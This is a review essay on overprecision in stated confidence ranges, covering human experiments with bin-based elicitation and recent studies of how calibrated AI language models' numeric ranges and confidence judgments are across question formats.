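When a question supplies bins, respondents may assume that the bins mark out the plausible answers, and they tend to spread some probability over whatever bins they see. As a result, people with the same knowledge give different probabilities when a form divides the possibilities differently, a bias called *partition dependence*. For example, someone who spreads probability evenly over five bins covers 50 degrees if each bin is 10 degrees wide and 100 degrees if each is 20 degrees wide.

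Haran and colleagues used four bin layouts in the Washington experiment to test whether the layout affected coverage. The bins together spanned either 100 or 200 degrees, with open-ended bins beyond, and were divided into ten or twenty, so each was 5, 10 or 20 degrees wide. Every layout gave significantly higher coverage than the range format, and coverage did not differ significantly between layouts. But with about 23 people per layout, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Coverage in the two layouts with 10-degree bins was 81% and 69%, and chance could explain even that gap.

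The layout did affect how wide the ranges were. People who saw twenty bins gave some probability to 6.4 of them on average, compared with 4.2 for people who saw ten. Covering the same span of temperatures would have taken twice as many of the narrower bins, so people made only about half the necessary adjustment. Bin size seems to have mattered more than the length of the scale. When the bins were 10 degrees wide, ranges were almost equally wide on the 100-degree and 200-degree scales.

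Bins also set a minimum width for the range. A person who knows that John F. Kennedy won in 1960 can be no more precise than putting 100% on the 1960s, and the calculation turns this into a range most of a decade wide. This raises coverage on easy questions without improving judgment.

A badly chosen scale can also exclude the true value. Haran and colleagues give the example of an online calculator from Freddie Mac, an American mortgage company, which asked prospective buyers how fast their home would gain value and rejected any figure below zero. At one point between 2007 and 2010, average American house prices were falling by as much as 12% a year, but users could not enter such a forecast. Open-ended bins at both extremes, which both temperature experiments had, prevent this problem.

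### Do people become less sure, or only write wider ranges?

The SPIES experiments used the bins both to change people's ranges and to measure them. Hu and Simmons argued in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?* (2022) that this leaves two possible explanations for the wider ranges. Filling in the bins may make people less sure of themselves, or people may feel obliged to give some probability to bins they consider impossible, which would widen the calculated range without changing their beliefs.

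Hu and Simmons ran ten preregistered studies in which participants made a prediction, such as how many points a football team would score or what percentage of respondents preferred Thanksgiving to Christmas. Some participants also filled in a full distribution. Depending on the study, the comparison group gave a 90% range or did nothing extra. Everyone then rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that their prediction was right or nearly right, and estimated the percentage chance of this. In one study, they could also bet a 20-cent bonus on their prediction.

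Filling in a distribution usually made people more confident, although Hu and Simmons had expected the opposite. In one study, people predicted football scores and estimated the chance that their prediction was within five points of the truth. Those who had filled in the bins gave estimates 4.3 percentage points higher than those who had only made a prediction. This made their overconfidence worse, because people put the chance at about 60% on average, while predictions came that close only 38% of the time. Hu and Simmons made 46 such comparisons across nine studies, one for each question. The great majority went in the same direction, and the few exceptions all came from one study and could have been due to chance. The effect was small, and it shrank as people moved from their first prediction to their fourth.

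Still, in most of the studies that allowed the comparison, the 90% ranges that Hu and Simmons calculated from the probabilities people assigned to bins were wider than the 90% ranges people stated directly. Two studies of basketball scores help explain how bins can both widen ranges and raise confidence. Some participants first ticked every bin that might contain the answer and then filled in the probabilities. More than 60% of them gave probability to bins they had just left unticked, as if the form required it. Across the studies, most participants also put more than half of their probability on the three bins nearest their prediction, and seeing it concentrated there may have reassured them.

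This is less damaging for someone who only needs a calibrated range, because the SPIES ranges did contain the truth more often, whatever the participants privately believed. Bins may make ranges better calibrated without making them more faithful to those beliefs. But if part of the width comes from the question's format, that part won't adjust to how much the respondent knows.

Hu and Simmons also doubt that the width of a range measures confidence at all. In the football study with the betting option, people's willingness to bet on their predictions correlated modestly with their confidence ratings and likelihood estimates (0.28), but hardly at all with the width of their stated ranges (−0.05).

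In Haran and colleagues' election-year experiment, half of the participants stated their ranges before seeing any bins, and half did so after using SPIES for eight other presidents. The stated ranges averaged 15.6 years without this practice and 20.8 years with it. Both groups stated their ranges directly, so the objection that bins stretch the ranges doesn't apply to this result. Haran and colleagues concluded that SPIES had led people to consider more possibilities.

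This carry-over effect is unreliable, however. Hu and Simmons failed to reproduce it in what they describe as a cleaner test. Haran's later experiments found it even between questions with unrelated content, but only under certain conditions. In one experiment, practice with SPIES improved people's later ranges when the values they could recall were fairly similar and the bins covered a much wider span, but had no effect when those values were diverse. In another, practice helped people who had studied a set of values for a moderate time, but not those who had seen it very briefly or for very long. Even in the original experiment, the ranges people stated after practice were little more than half as wide as those from the bins.

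### What holds across the studies

The experiments that report coverage for more than one way of obtaining a range can be set side by side.

| Experiment | Confidence level | Range format | Two-point format | Full-distribution format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soll and Klayman | 80% | 39% | 57% | not tested |
| Haran and colleagues, Pittsburgh temperatures | 90% | 74% | 74% | 88% |
| Haran and colleagues, Washington temperatures | 90% | 29% | not tested | 74% |
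| Haran and colleagues, election years | 90% | 54% | not tested | 77% |

The most dependable finding is that the range format, which asks for both ends of a range in one question, performs poorly. It came last or tied for last every time, and it also did worse than interval evaluation in the experiments with identical ranges.

It is much harder to predict how much a different format will help. Two-point questions raised coverage by 18 points in one study and not at all in another, while full distributions raised it by 15 to 45 points. Only the Pittsburgh figure of 88% comes close to its confidence level, and it is based on forecasts of nearly the same weather. Changing the format should reduce the shortfall, but finding out how much remains still requires measuring coverage on questions with known answers.

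Changing how the question was asked did not make people's estimates more accurate. In all three of Haran and colleagues' experiments, the midpoints of SPIES ranges were no closer to the truth than the midpoints of stated ranges. Hu and Simmons likewise found that filling in a distribution before making a prediction did not make the prediction more accurate. If a person's ranges miss because they are in the wrong place, a new format can help only by making them wide enough to include the true value.

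In a comment that appears in *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), the psychologist Jon Baron says he thinks that no mathematical fix for people's ranges will work consistently, but that "some psychological manipulations might help a lot". The experiments support the idea that changing the question might help a lot. But they give no reason to expect it to work more consistently than a mathematical correction, since the two-point format closed almost half of the gap for Soll and Klayman and none of it in Pittsburgh.

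## Why do people and AI models state ranges that are too narrow?

People state ranges that are too narrow for several reasons. Random error in placing the two ends explains a small part of the problem. More of it seems to come from relying on a few remembered examples, preferring informative answers, and not knowing how to widen a range to reflect how unsure they feel. Each of these causes could have a counterpart in AI models, but the causes in models are far less certain because the results so far fit several explanations about equally well.

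### Random error in placing the ends

Nobody can state the quantiles of their own belief exactly. These errors lower coverage on average, even when they are as likely to widen a range as to narrow it, because a bell-shaped distribution has more probability just inside the ends of a range than just outside them.

Random errors in placing the ends of a range can lower coverage even when the ranges are the right width on average. Soll and Klayman give the example of a person whose belief about a date is a bell curve centred on 1820, with a standard deviation of 15.6 years. The correct 80% range is 1800 to 1840. If the person places each end five years too close to the centre, the range holds 66% of the probability. If each end is five years too far out, it holds 89%. The first error lowers coverage by 14 points and the second raises it by only 9, so someone who makes both equally often will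 have coverage of about 78%.

This loss is small. Soll and Klayman found 39% coverage when they asked for both ends of an 80% range in one question. Slips could explain that figure only if the typical slip in the example exceeded 35 years, although each end should be only 20 years from the centre. The lower end would then be above the upper end more than a fifth of the time.

To separate random error from bias, Soll and Klayman asked each person several questions on each subject. They used the person's ranges to calculate how far the truth should have been from their central estimates on average, then compared that with the actual average distance. Random errors that make some ranges too wide and others too narrow largely cancel in the first average, so a larger actual distance indicates a consistent tendency to give narrow ranges. They concluded that this tendency was the main cause of low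 coverage. In some cases, people's ranges were only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

Models also make random errors, since software picks their tokens partly by chance, and Leban and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's ranges varied a great deal between attempts at the same tasks. Random error alone could conceivably explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's 79.1% coverage on news forecasts, if each end of its 90% ranges had a typical error of about half its distance from the centre. To explain DeepSeek v3.2's 61.5% coverage, the typical error would have to be about the whole distance, which is hard to believe.

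### Relying on a few examples

Juslin, Winman and Hansson trace much of the bias to memory. In their account, which they present most fully in *The naïve intuitive statistician* (2007), people describe the few examples they recall accurately but treat them as if they were the whole population. Hansson and colleagues spell out the steps for someone estimating the population of Burma:

1. The person recalls a fact about Burma, such as that it is in Asia.
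2. The person brings to mind the populations of a few other Asian countries.
3. The person takes the spread of those figures as the spread of plausible values for Burma. For a 100% range, the ends are the smallest and largest figures recalled.

The chance that this 100% range contains the truth depends only on the number of examples. Suppose the person recalls n countries at random, and Burma is one more random draw from the same group. If you rank all n + 1 populations, Burma is equally likely to take any place. It falls outside the range only if it comes first or last, which has a probability of 2/(n + 1). The range therefore contains Burma's population with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), which is 50% for three examples, 60% for four and 75% for seven. Reaching 90% would take 19 examples. When Hansson and colleagues simulated the process with the actual populations of 188 countries, the "100%"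 ranges based on three examples contained half of the true values.

Ranges for lower confidence levels also contain the truth too rarely. A 50% range that someone reads off four examples will contain the truth only about 34% of the time. Four examples usually spread less than the population they come from, which on its own would reduce coverage from 50% to 39%. They also tend to be off-centre, which reduces it by another five points.

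#### Why judging a range is easier

A small sample does much less harm to someone who judges a range than to someone who produces one. Suppose the range is 25 to 60 million people, and 60% of Asian countries have populations within it. A judge who recalls four countries and counts how many are in the range may get 50% or 75%, but because some judges will be too low and others too high, the average over many of them will be about 60%.

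People producing a range choose its ends to fit the countries they recall, so it fits those countries better than others. When the range is wrong, it is nearly always too narrow. Juslin, Winman and Hansson therefore expected people to be much better calibrated when evaluating ranges than when producing them, and their experiments confirmed this.

#### What limits the number of examples?

People may state ranges that are too narrow because they have met too few examples or because they can hold only a few in mind at once. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2004), in *Probability Intervals and Sample Constraints*, tested this by teaching 26 people the incomes of 136 invented companies. Half the people went through the list twice and half went through it four times, with feedback. The extra training produced more correct estimates but no better calibration. A simulated person who recalled five companies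 at a time fitted both groups best, so the researchers suggested that limited working memory makes the ranges too narrow. However, the groups were small, and the simulation failed to predict a difference between them in how wide their ranges were.

Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) reached a similar conclusion from four experiments. Their participants sometimes guessed values that they demonstrably knew to be the least likely. We would expect this if people base a guess on the few examples that come to mind rather than on everything they know.

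A limit on working memory would also explain why expertise helps so little. An expert may recall no more examples than a novice, but the expert's examples will be more similar to the case in question, so the expert's range will be narrower and better centred without being more likely to contain the truth. McKenzie and colleagues found roughly this pattern. On questions about percentages, experts' 90% ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' 41%. On questions about quantities, the figures were 43% and 36%, so expertise may help a little more than this explanation implies.

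A language model has no obvious counterpart to a limit of five remembered items. But models often write out two or three comparable cases before they answer, and a model that fitted its range to those cases would make the same mistake. This is conjecture, but one could test it by giving a model more comparison cases, chosen so that its best estimate stays the same, and checking whether its ranges widen.

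### Preferring an informative answer

People usually give ranges to someone who wants to use them, and a very wide range is of little use. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) had participants rank estimates in order of preference, and the rankings fitted a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. They later argued that people who produce estimates respond to the same preferences. A listener can see immediately whether an answer is informative but often learns only later whether it was right, so the reward for a narrow range comes first.

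Yaniv and Foster compared casual estimates with formal ones on 42 general-knowledge questions. One group answered as they would if a friend had asked in conversation, and could be as vague or precise as they liked. For the date of the first transatlantic flight, they could choose a century, a decade or a single year. Another group gave 95% ranges, which were not significantly wider than the casual ones. The 95% ranges contained the truth 43% of the time, compared with 46% for the casual answers, excluding those that covered the whole scale. Asking for 95% confidence seems to have made almost no difference.

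In *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (2008), people could make their answers as coarse as they wanted. They still often gave answers that fell short of their own standard of confidence, because a coarser answer would have been uninformative. They did this most when they knew little, which is when a wide range matters most. Letting them say "don't know" meant they no longer had to choose between an uninformative answer and one they weren't confident enough in.

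Listeners seem to expect stated ranges to be too narrow. McKenzie and colleagues asked 136 students to predict how often other people's 90% ranges would contain the true value. The students predicted 48% for novices, which was close to the real figure, and 75% for experts, which was far too high.

#### Do money and a different question help?

If people narrow their ranges out of conversational habit, giving them a reason to drop the habit should reduce overprecision. In *Confidence Interval Estimation Tasks and the Economics of Overconfidence*, Cesarini, Sandewall and Johannesson (2003) paid people for performance and asked them how many of a set of ranges contained the truth (frequency questions). Together, these changes cut measured overconfidence by about 65%. They concluded that people have "a deep aversion to setting broad confidence intervals" and called the underlying trade-off socially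 rational.

The 65% figure is too high as a measure of how much the ranges improved, because a person can appear much less overconfident on a frequency question without widening any of their ranges.

#### Can narrow ranges be reasonable?

The philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern argue that a narrow range can be a sensible answer to the question asked. If someone asks what range the United Kingdom's population falls in, "60 to 80 million" is more informative than "50 to 100 million" because it rules out more answers. If the question is which number you are 95% sure the population exceeds, "60 million" and "50 million" are equally specific, so there is no reason to prefer the riskier one. This would explain why people's ranges barely change with the confidence level, and why asking for each end separately can produce wider ranges.

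Dorst and Mandelkern also simulated people whose beliefs were perfectly calibrated but who gave up some accuracy to be informative. The ranges these simulated people gave were far too narrow. They add that true 90% ranges would be nearly useless in everyday life. For example, a dinner guest who expects to arrive at about 5:30 would have to say they'll arrive between 5 and 8.

This explanation accounts well for why the range format does worst, but it can't be complete. McKenzie and colleagues told participants to expect about four misses in forty questions, which leaves little doubt about what a 90% range means, but the participants' ranges missed about 24 times. Asking for each end separately should also remove the reward for being narrow, yet the 80% ranges that Soll and Klayman obtained this way still contained the true value only 57% of the time.

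### Sensing ignorance without allowing for it

Alpert and Raiffa urged their students to admit what they didn't know. Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, found that people often do sense their ignorance but don't account for it correctly. Their experiments distinguish variation in the world from uncertainty about that variation. For example, commuting times in Atlanta vary from worker to worker. Someone who knew the exact distribution could state the chance that a randomly chosen worker commutes for 15 to 29 minutes. Everyone else should spread their probability more widely than the true distribution, because they may be wrong about its centre or shape.

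In their clearest experiment, 960 people who had passed a maths quiz answered questions about six subjects, including commuting times, incomes and house prices. Each subject had five categories. Half of the participants estimated the percentage of people or items in the most common category, whichever that was. The other half chose the category they believed was most common, then estimated the chance that a random case would fall in it. The second group should have given lower figures, because they might have chosen the wrong category.

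| Question | Average answer | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|
| How much is in the most common category, whichever it is? | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| How likely is a case to fall in the category you chose? | 41.0% | 28.0% |

People judged the variation in the world almost perfectly, then gave nearly the same answer when asked about their own choice. On average, they made almost no allowance for having chosen the wrong category.

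The average combines two opposite effects. Soll and colleagues asked some participants how sure they were that they could identify the most common category. Among those who were not at all confident, the people who chose a category gave figures 14 points lower than the people who did not have to choose, so they did take their ignorance into account. Among the extremely confident, the people who chose gave figures 15 points higher. Raising the figure is always wrong, because even knowing for certain which category is most common doesn't put more cases in it. People seem to average their confidence with their estimate of the variation, when doubt should only lower the probability.

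An earlier experiment in the same paper shows the same neglect when people give whole distributions. Soll and colleagues asked 594 people to divide probability among bins, and told about half of them the true median. Knowing the median made people's answers more accurate, which would have justified concentrating their probability more, but they concentrated it no more than the people who weren't told. On average, people overstated by about 10 percentage points the chance that a case would fall in the bins they favoured. In another experiment, people did not spread their probability more widely after a helpful hint was taken away halfway through.

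These results are also the best evidence against the claim that people give narrow ranges merely to be informative. People filling in bins have no obvious conversational reason to give a narrow answer, and Soll and colleagues paid them bonuses using a formula that pays the most on average for an honest answer, yet they were still overprecise. The lack of a conversational reason is stronger evidence here than the bonuses, because the bonuses averaged only 55 cents in the bins experiment and participants did not see the formula.

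A model that made this mistake would report how much the world varies, or how precise its data are, and leave out the chance that its own estimate is wrong. This could explain why the newer models' ranges in Vivalt's study, where the instructions named both kinds of uncertainty, were much wider than those in Leban and colleagues' tasks, where models had to find the sources of error themselves. But the tasks differed in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm this. A more direct test would ask a model the same pair of questions about the most common category and check whether its answers differ as they should.

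### Answering from one slice of a belief

Epstein and colleagues proposed an explanation specific to language models, the perception-tunnel theory. It assumes that a model's training and the question together imply a full distribution of plausible answers, but each response draws on only one continuous slice of it. The slice starts at a random place and holds a fixed share β of the probability. The model treats the slice as the whole distribution.

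If β is 0.65, for example, one response might draw on the lowest 65% of the distribution and another on the highest 65%. When asked for a range with confidence 1 − α, the model gives the central 1 − α of that portion. If the full distribution is calibrated, coverage is therefore (1 − α)β, which cannot exceed β however high the requested confidence. An appendix to the paper gives coverage as (1 − α)/β, but this must be a mistake, since that value can exceed 1 when β is 0.65.

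This would explain why GPT-4o-mini's coverage on Fermi questions stayed flat between the 90% and 99% levels. The table compares its coverage with three predictions: a slice of 65%; a range read off five remembered examples, assuming evenly spread values; and ranges that are all too narrow by the same factor, with the factor chosen to match the result at the 90% level. Random errors of a fixed size would give the same figures as the single factor.

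| Confidence level | GPT-4o-mini's coverage | Slice of 65% | Five examples | Single factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 59% | 60% | 63% |
| 95% | 59% | 62% | 63% | 71% |
| 99% | 64% | 64% | 66% | 84% |

The single factor fits badly, because its prediction of 84% is far from 64% when the standard error, with 500 questions, is about 2 percentage points. The slice fits reasonably well, though its prediction at the 90% level is about two standard errors too low. Five examples fit about as well as the slice, because ranges requested at 90%, 95% or 99% confidence all end near the most extreme examples. FermiEval's results therefore don't show whether a model neglects the tails of its belief or relies on a handful of cases.

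#### The pattern in news forecasts

Qin and Andriushchenko's results also favour explanations in which something cuts off the tails. Suppose a model's 90% ranges have 75% coverage, as GPT-5.1's roughly did. The slice theory predicts coverage of 67% at the 80% level and 79% at the 95% level, so the shortfall grows from 13 to 16 points. If the ranges were all too narrow by a single factor, coverage would be 63% and 83%, and the shortfall would shrink from 17 to 12 points. The shortfall grew for all three models that they tested at several levels.

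But a growing shortfall has a simpler explanation. If a model gives calibrated ranges for 65% of questions and gets the other 35% so wrong that its ranges always miss, perhaps by confusing thousands with millions, its coverage will also be 0.65 times the confidence level. Gemini 3 Pro's very large misses on big quantities suggest that such errors do occur.

Mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect. FermiEval lists 10¹³ as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, but the state's area is about 119,000 square kilometres and a penny covers about 2.85 square centimetres, which gives roughly 4 × 10¹⁴. A model that gave a good range would have counted as wrong. One example doesn't show how common such mistakes are, but a benchmark with many of them would produce flat coverage whatever ranges the model gave.

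The theory's more distinctive prediction is that, if each response draws on a different slice, a model's ranges for the same question should move up and down between attempts, and narrower ranges should move more. Epstein and colleagues use this idea to derive a way of combining repeated ranges, but their experiments don't test the theory itself. GPT-6 Astra's ranges varied across Leban and colleagues' repeated runs, which is consistent with the theory, but a model that writes different code on each attempt would also produce varying ranges.

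The theory also lets β differ between models and questions. β would have to be about 0.4 to fit Leban and colleagues' tasks and close to 1 to fit the newest models in Vivalt's. Without a reason for the difference, β mostly restates the coverage. A slice also cannot explain estimates that are wrong to begin with, such as the health percentages that models greatly underestimated in Hobor and colleagues' study.

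#### The effect of writing out an argument

In an appendix, Epstein and colleagues suggest why a model's ranges might be too narrow. A model often writes out its reasoning before answering, and every later token depends on what it has already written. Asked how many pounds of ants there are on Earth, the model may first write down a figure for the number of ants. The range it then gives may reflect only uncertainty about how much an ant weighs, even if another attempt would have started from ten times as many ants.

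The effect of reasoning on a model's uncertainty is measured as the uncertainty in its answers before any reasoning, minus the average uncertainty that remains afterward. This difference can't be negative. A positive value can be appropriate, since a sound calculation should reduce a model's uncertainty. It is a fault when the reasoning rests on an arbitrary starting figure that the model then treats as known.

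The appendix reports no measurements of whether longer work makes models stick to their early assumptions. That could explain the lower coverage after long searches in QuantSightBench, but harder questions are at least as plausible a cause. Comparing short and long reasoning on the same questions would separate the two explanations.

### Learning from human text and human approval

Language models first learn to predict text, most of which people wrote. If people's ranges are too narrow, a model that imitates them well will also state ranges that are too narrow. Like people's ranges, GPT-4o-mini's ranges on general-knowledge questions are too wide at low confidence levels and too narrow at high ones. This similarity is weak evidence of imitation, because any system that ignores the confidence level will show the same pattern.

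Imitation could also lower coverage when a model has less information than the people whose writing it learned from. A hydrologist who has measured a river can justifiably give a narrow range for its length. A model that has learned how narrow such ranges usually are, but has little information about this river, may put an equally narrow range around a poor estimate. This is conjecture, but if it is right, coverage should be lowest for weaker models and obscure facts. Claude Haiku 4.5 did have lower coverage than the larger Claude Opus 4.5 on Hobor and colleagues' population statistics, though Haiku's less accurate estimates would lower its coverage regardless of why its ranges were as wide as they were.

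After this first stage, developers commonly train models to give the kinds of answers that people prefer when comparing alternatives. If these raters resemble Yaniv and Foster's respondents, 90% of whom preferred a narrow range that they knew to be wrong, this training will reward narrow ranges. Raters can see how informative an answer is without checking whether it is true, so the reward for informativeness again comes first. Training on problems with a single checkable answer wouldn't necessarily help, because a reward for the right number gives no credit for an honest range around it.

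Results from 2025 and 2026 show that overprecision varies across models and questions. Newer models did better than older ones in tests by Vivalt and by Qin and Andriushchenko, but developers change a model's size, data, reasoning and approval training together, so we can't tell from these comparisons which change mattered. In Renda and colleagues' study, the distributions were even too wide on the Glassdoor questions, which a general push towards narrow answers would not produce. Epstein and colleagues also found overprecision in three open-weight models with between 1.1 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), so the problem is not limited to one company's methods.

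A cleaner experiment would ask one model the same range questions before and after its approval training. If coverage fell, the model probably had a better sense of its uncertainty than its ranges now show, and asking a different question might recover it. If the ranges were just as narrow beforehand, the cause would have to be the text the model learned from or how it arrives at an estimate, rather than approval training.

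## Do question formats that help people also help AI models?

The formats that make people's ranges less overprecise have not clearly helped AI models so far, but most of the evidence is indirect. Some researchers compared formats without including a plain range question. Others tested formats on single answers or probabilities, and those results may not carry over to ranges. However, naming the confidence level and allowing more reasoning raised coverage for at least some models.

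### Quantiles and distribution shapes

Renda and colleagues made the closest comparison. They put their questions about population statistics to o4-mini and GPT-4o in three formats, the first of which was the one in their main test:

- **Parameters.** The model chooses a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and gives its two parameters. For a lognormal, one of these is the logarithm of the median, which is easy to get wrong.
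- **Five quantiles.** The model gives the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles. The instructions explain the first as a value with "only a 5 percent chance the true value is below this".
- **Mean and standard deviation.** The model gives its best guess and a number for how uncertain it is.

Renda and colleagues concluded that the choice of question format had no "consequential impact" on accuracy or calibration. Hobor and colleagues describe the same research a little more favourably, as showing modest gains from different formats.

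This is only a partial test of what helps people. The three formats did not include the range format, which did worst in the human experiments, so the comparison can't show whether quantiles are better than a plain range. The models also gave all five quantiles in one reply. Soll and Klayman's participants gave less overprecise ranges when they answered separate questions about the two ends, but a model that has just written its 5% quantile still has that number in context when it chooses its 95% quantile.

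The formats also overlapped. Before giving parameters, the models had to explain the range they expected and how their parameters translated into quantiles and credible intervals. A model that follows those instructions has already worked out much of what the quantile format requires.

One of the calibration measures was also insensitive to the tails. It counted how many true values fell in each quarter of the models' distributions, so a value just above the 75% quantile, which a 90% range would include, counted the same as one far above the 95% quantile, which the range would miss.

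Vivalt got nearly calibrated 80% ranges by asking models for the 10% and 90% quantiles, but did not ask the same models for plain ranges, so the format may not explain the calibration. A proper test would be to ask for the low quantile in one conversation and the high quantile in another, then compare the coverage with that of plain ranges from the same model on the same questions.

### Judging a range of fixed width

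People are much less overprecise when they judge a range than when they produce one. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) built a test, LifeEval, that resembles the judging format. A typical question asks a model to estimate the age at death of an American man who has lived at least 25 years, and to state how certain it is that the estimate is within 5 years of the truth. A model that answers 78 is in effect judging the range 73 to 83. Other questions allow an error of 1, 10 or 20 years.

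The researchers calculated the true probability of each range from official American life tables. For each age in the range, they multiplied the chance of surviving to that age by the chance of then dying at that age, and added up the results. This removed the effect of luck in individual outcomes.

They tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025. Five were reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, and six were ordinary chat models.

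| Group of answers | Average stated confidence | Average true probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, all widths | 53.5% | 54.2% |
| Chat models, all widths | 66.5% | 52.8% |
| All models, within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| All models, within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The best possible guesses would have had an average true probability of 56.8%. Most models came within four points of that, so they centred their ranges well. Their mistakes were mainly in estimating how much probability a range of that width would contain.

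When Michael and colleagues grouped answers by stated confidence, the typical gap between confidence and true probability was 3.7 percentage points for reasoning models and 15 for chat models. Opposite errors cancelling out therefore doesn't fully explain the reasoning models' good average.

Chat models did badly because their confidence responded too little to the width of the range. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grew as questions became harder. A model scores 0 if its confidence fully adjusts to difficulty and about 1 if it doesn't adjust at all. Reasoning models averaged 0.17 and chat models 0.73, and Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. Its average confidence stayed at about 80% whether it had to be right within one year or twenty. This resembles the behavior of the older models whose ranges stayed the same width whatever confidence level the researchers requested.

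In the adaptive procedure, the questioner widens or narrows a range until the judge's probability reaches 90%. This can't work on a model like Claude Haiku 3, whose probability barely changes with the width of the range, but it might work on a reasoning model. At the widest setting, models were on average underconfident, so a questioner who widened each range until the model's probability reached 90% would probably get ranges that contained the truth more than 90% of the time. Making ranges too wide is a safer error than the usual one of making them too narrow, at least for lifespans.

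#### Why LifeEval doesn't settle the question

LifeEval did not test the same models on producing a 90% range for the same person's age at death. The reasoning models might have done equally well at that. The models also chose the centre of each range and judged that range in the same reply, whereas the people who did well in Hansson and colleagues' experiment judged ranges that someone else had produced.

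Lifespans may also be an unusually easy subject. The uncertainty comes almost entirely from variation in people's ages at death, which is well documented. LifeEval therefore hardly tests whether a model accounts for gaps in its own knowledge, which Soll and colleagues' participants failed to do.

Some models may have memorised the life tables. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 read every answer for signs of this, and it found strong evidence in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but almost none in those from Claude Sonnet 3.7. On the 692 questions where Sonnet 3.7 showed no sign of using the tables, its average confidence was 52.7% and the true probability was 54.3%, so memorised tables can't explain all the good results. The check is imperfect, since a model can use a table without mentioning it.

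### Confidence in a model's own answers

In another test, Michael and colleagues gave the models complete answers to judge. About half of the answers were deliberately false, and the researchers told each model that the answers were its own earlier ones. OpenAI's o3 gave an average confidence of 54%, close to the 52% of answers that were true, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave 96%. Asking a model to judge an answer instead of producing one therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration, and telling the model that the answer is its own may make calibration worse.

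*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested whether models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own. The researchers put the same answer to a multiple-choice question either in the model's previous reply or in the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. Across six open-weight models, putting the answer in the model's reply raised average confidence by 18 percentage points when the researchers asked for a percentage, and by 27 points when the model chose from a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with gaps of 11 and 22 points.

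The effect varied greatly between models. With percentages, it was 35 points for Qwen3 30B and less than 2 for Llama 3.1 70B. The effect also appeared on arithmetic problems with numerical answers, which are closer to range questions.

Models were better calibrated when an answer was presented as the user's instead of their own, but mainly because they became less confident in general. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found little difference between the models' confidence in right and wrong answers under either presentation. The probabilities for the four options should also have added up to 100%, since only one option could be correct. They still added up to between 198% and 315% when each answer appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when it appeared as the user's.

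The same researchers compared the models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The training raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points but widened the average gap between confidence and accuracy by 13 points. Putting the question in chat form widened the gap by nearly 3 more. For multiple-choice answers, most of the increase in the gap comes from training, and changing how the question is presented can undo only some of it.

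The experiment concerns single answers, so applying it to ranges is an extrapolation. Still, an overseer who wants a model to evaluate a range can easily open a new conversation, paste the range in as somebody else's, and ask about "the range" instead of "your range". This setup would also be closer to the human experiments.

### Dividing probability among all the possibilities

SPIES requires people to give a probability to every bin in a set that covers all the possibilities. Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, tested whether a model could provide both a complete set of possibilities and their probabilities, using a chess variant called Regent Chess. Each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and whoever captures the opponent's royal piece wins. During play, Joshi asked a small Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for the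 probability that each opposing piece was the royal one.

The model gave usable replies 90% of the time when it could name a few likely pieces and put the remaining probability under "other", but only 25% of the time when it had to list every opposing piece still in play. Nearly all of the failures left out a piece still on the board or included one that wasn't.

Joshi then gave the model the list of pieces and asked for probabilities in the same order. The model produced far more usable replies, but its probabilities depended on the order. In each of the three positions that allowed a meaningful check, shuffling the list changed the answers 2 to 15 times as much as repeating the question with the same list. A final version attached each probability to the name of a piece. Its share of usable replies was 22 percentage points higher than with the short list that included "other". When two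 prompts differed only in the order of the list, the answers still placed an average of 18% of the probability on different pieces, though some of that difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

These results don't show how well SPIES would work on a model, since Joshi used chess pieces instead of numerical bins and tested only one model. They do suggest that the questioner should write out the bins instead of leaving that to the model, and that each probability should appear next to its bin. Numerical bins have a natural order, so nobody would shuffle them, but a questioner could list them once from low to high and once from high to low to see whether the range changes.

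Renda and colleagues' models often still gave distributions that were too narrow, but this is weak evidence against bins. SPIES may help people because its outer bins draw their attention to values they would otherwise have ignored, and setting two parameters doesn't do that.

### Several weighted estimates in one reply

A model can also give several estimates in one reply, with a weight for each. In one example, OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol was given a description of Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, and asked how likely he was to both drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. Its single estimate was 2%. When it gave five, they were 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%.

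*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) compared the two formats on everyday inferences, such as whether it has rained if the ground is wet and people are carrying umbrellas. The models then received new information that should raise or lower the probability, such as news of a water-splashing festival nearby. In all fifteen set-ups, five weighted estimates reduced the share of answers at the ends of the scale, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. In most set-ups, the models also changed their answers less after receiving the new information. Fewer extreme answers could mean less overprecision, but smaller changes could mean that the models were neglecting evidence. The data record only the direction each answer should move, so they can't show whether either change was an improvement.

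A second study, Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), does include questions with known answers. Jhang told models that something had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one increased the average error by 10.7 percentage points for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and reduced it by 4.2 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The increase resembles what happened when people filled in bins they had just ruled out. A model that has to write five estimates may go below 100% merely to make them different, although Sonnet's result shows that this isn't inevitable.

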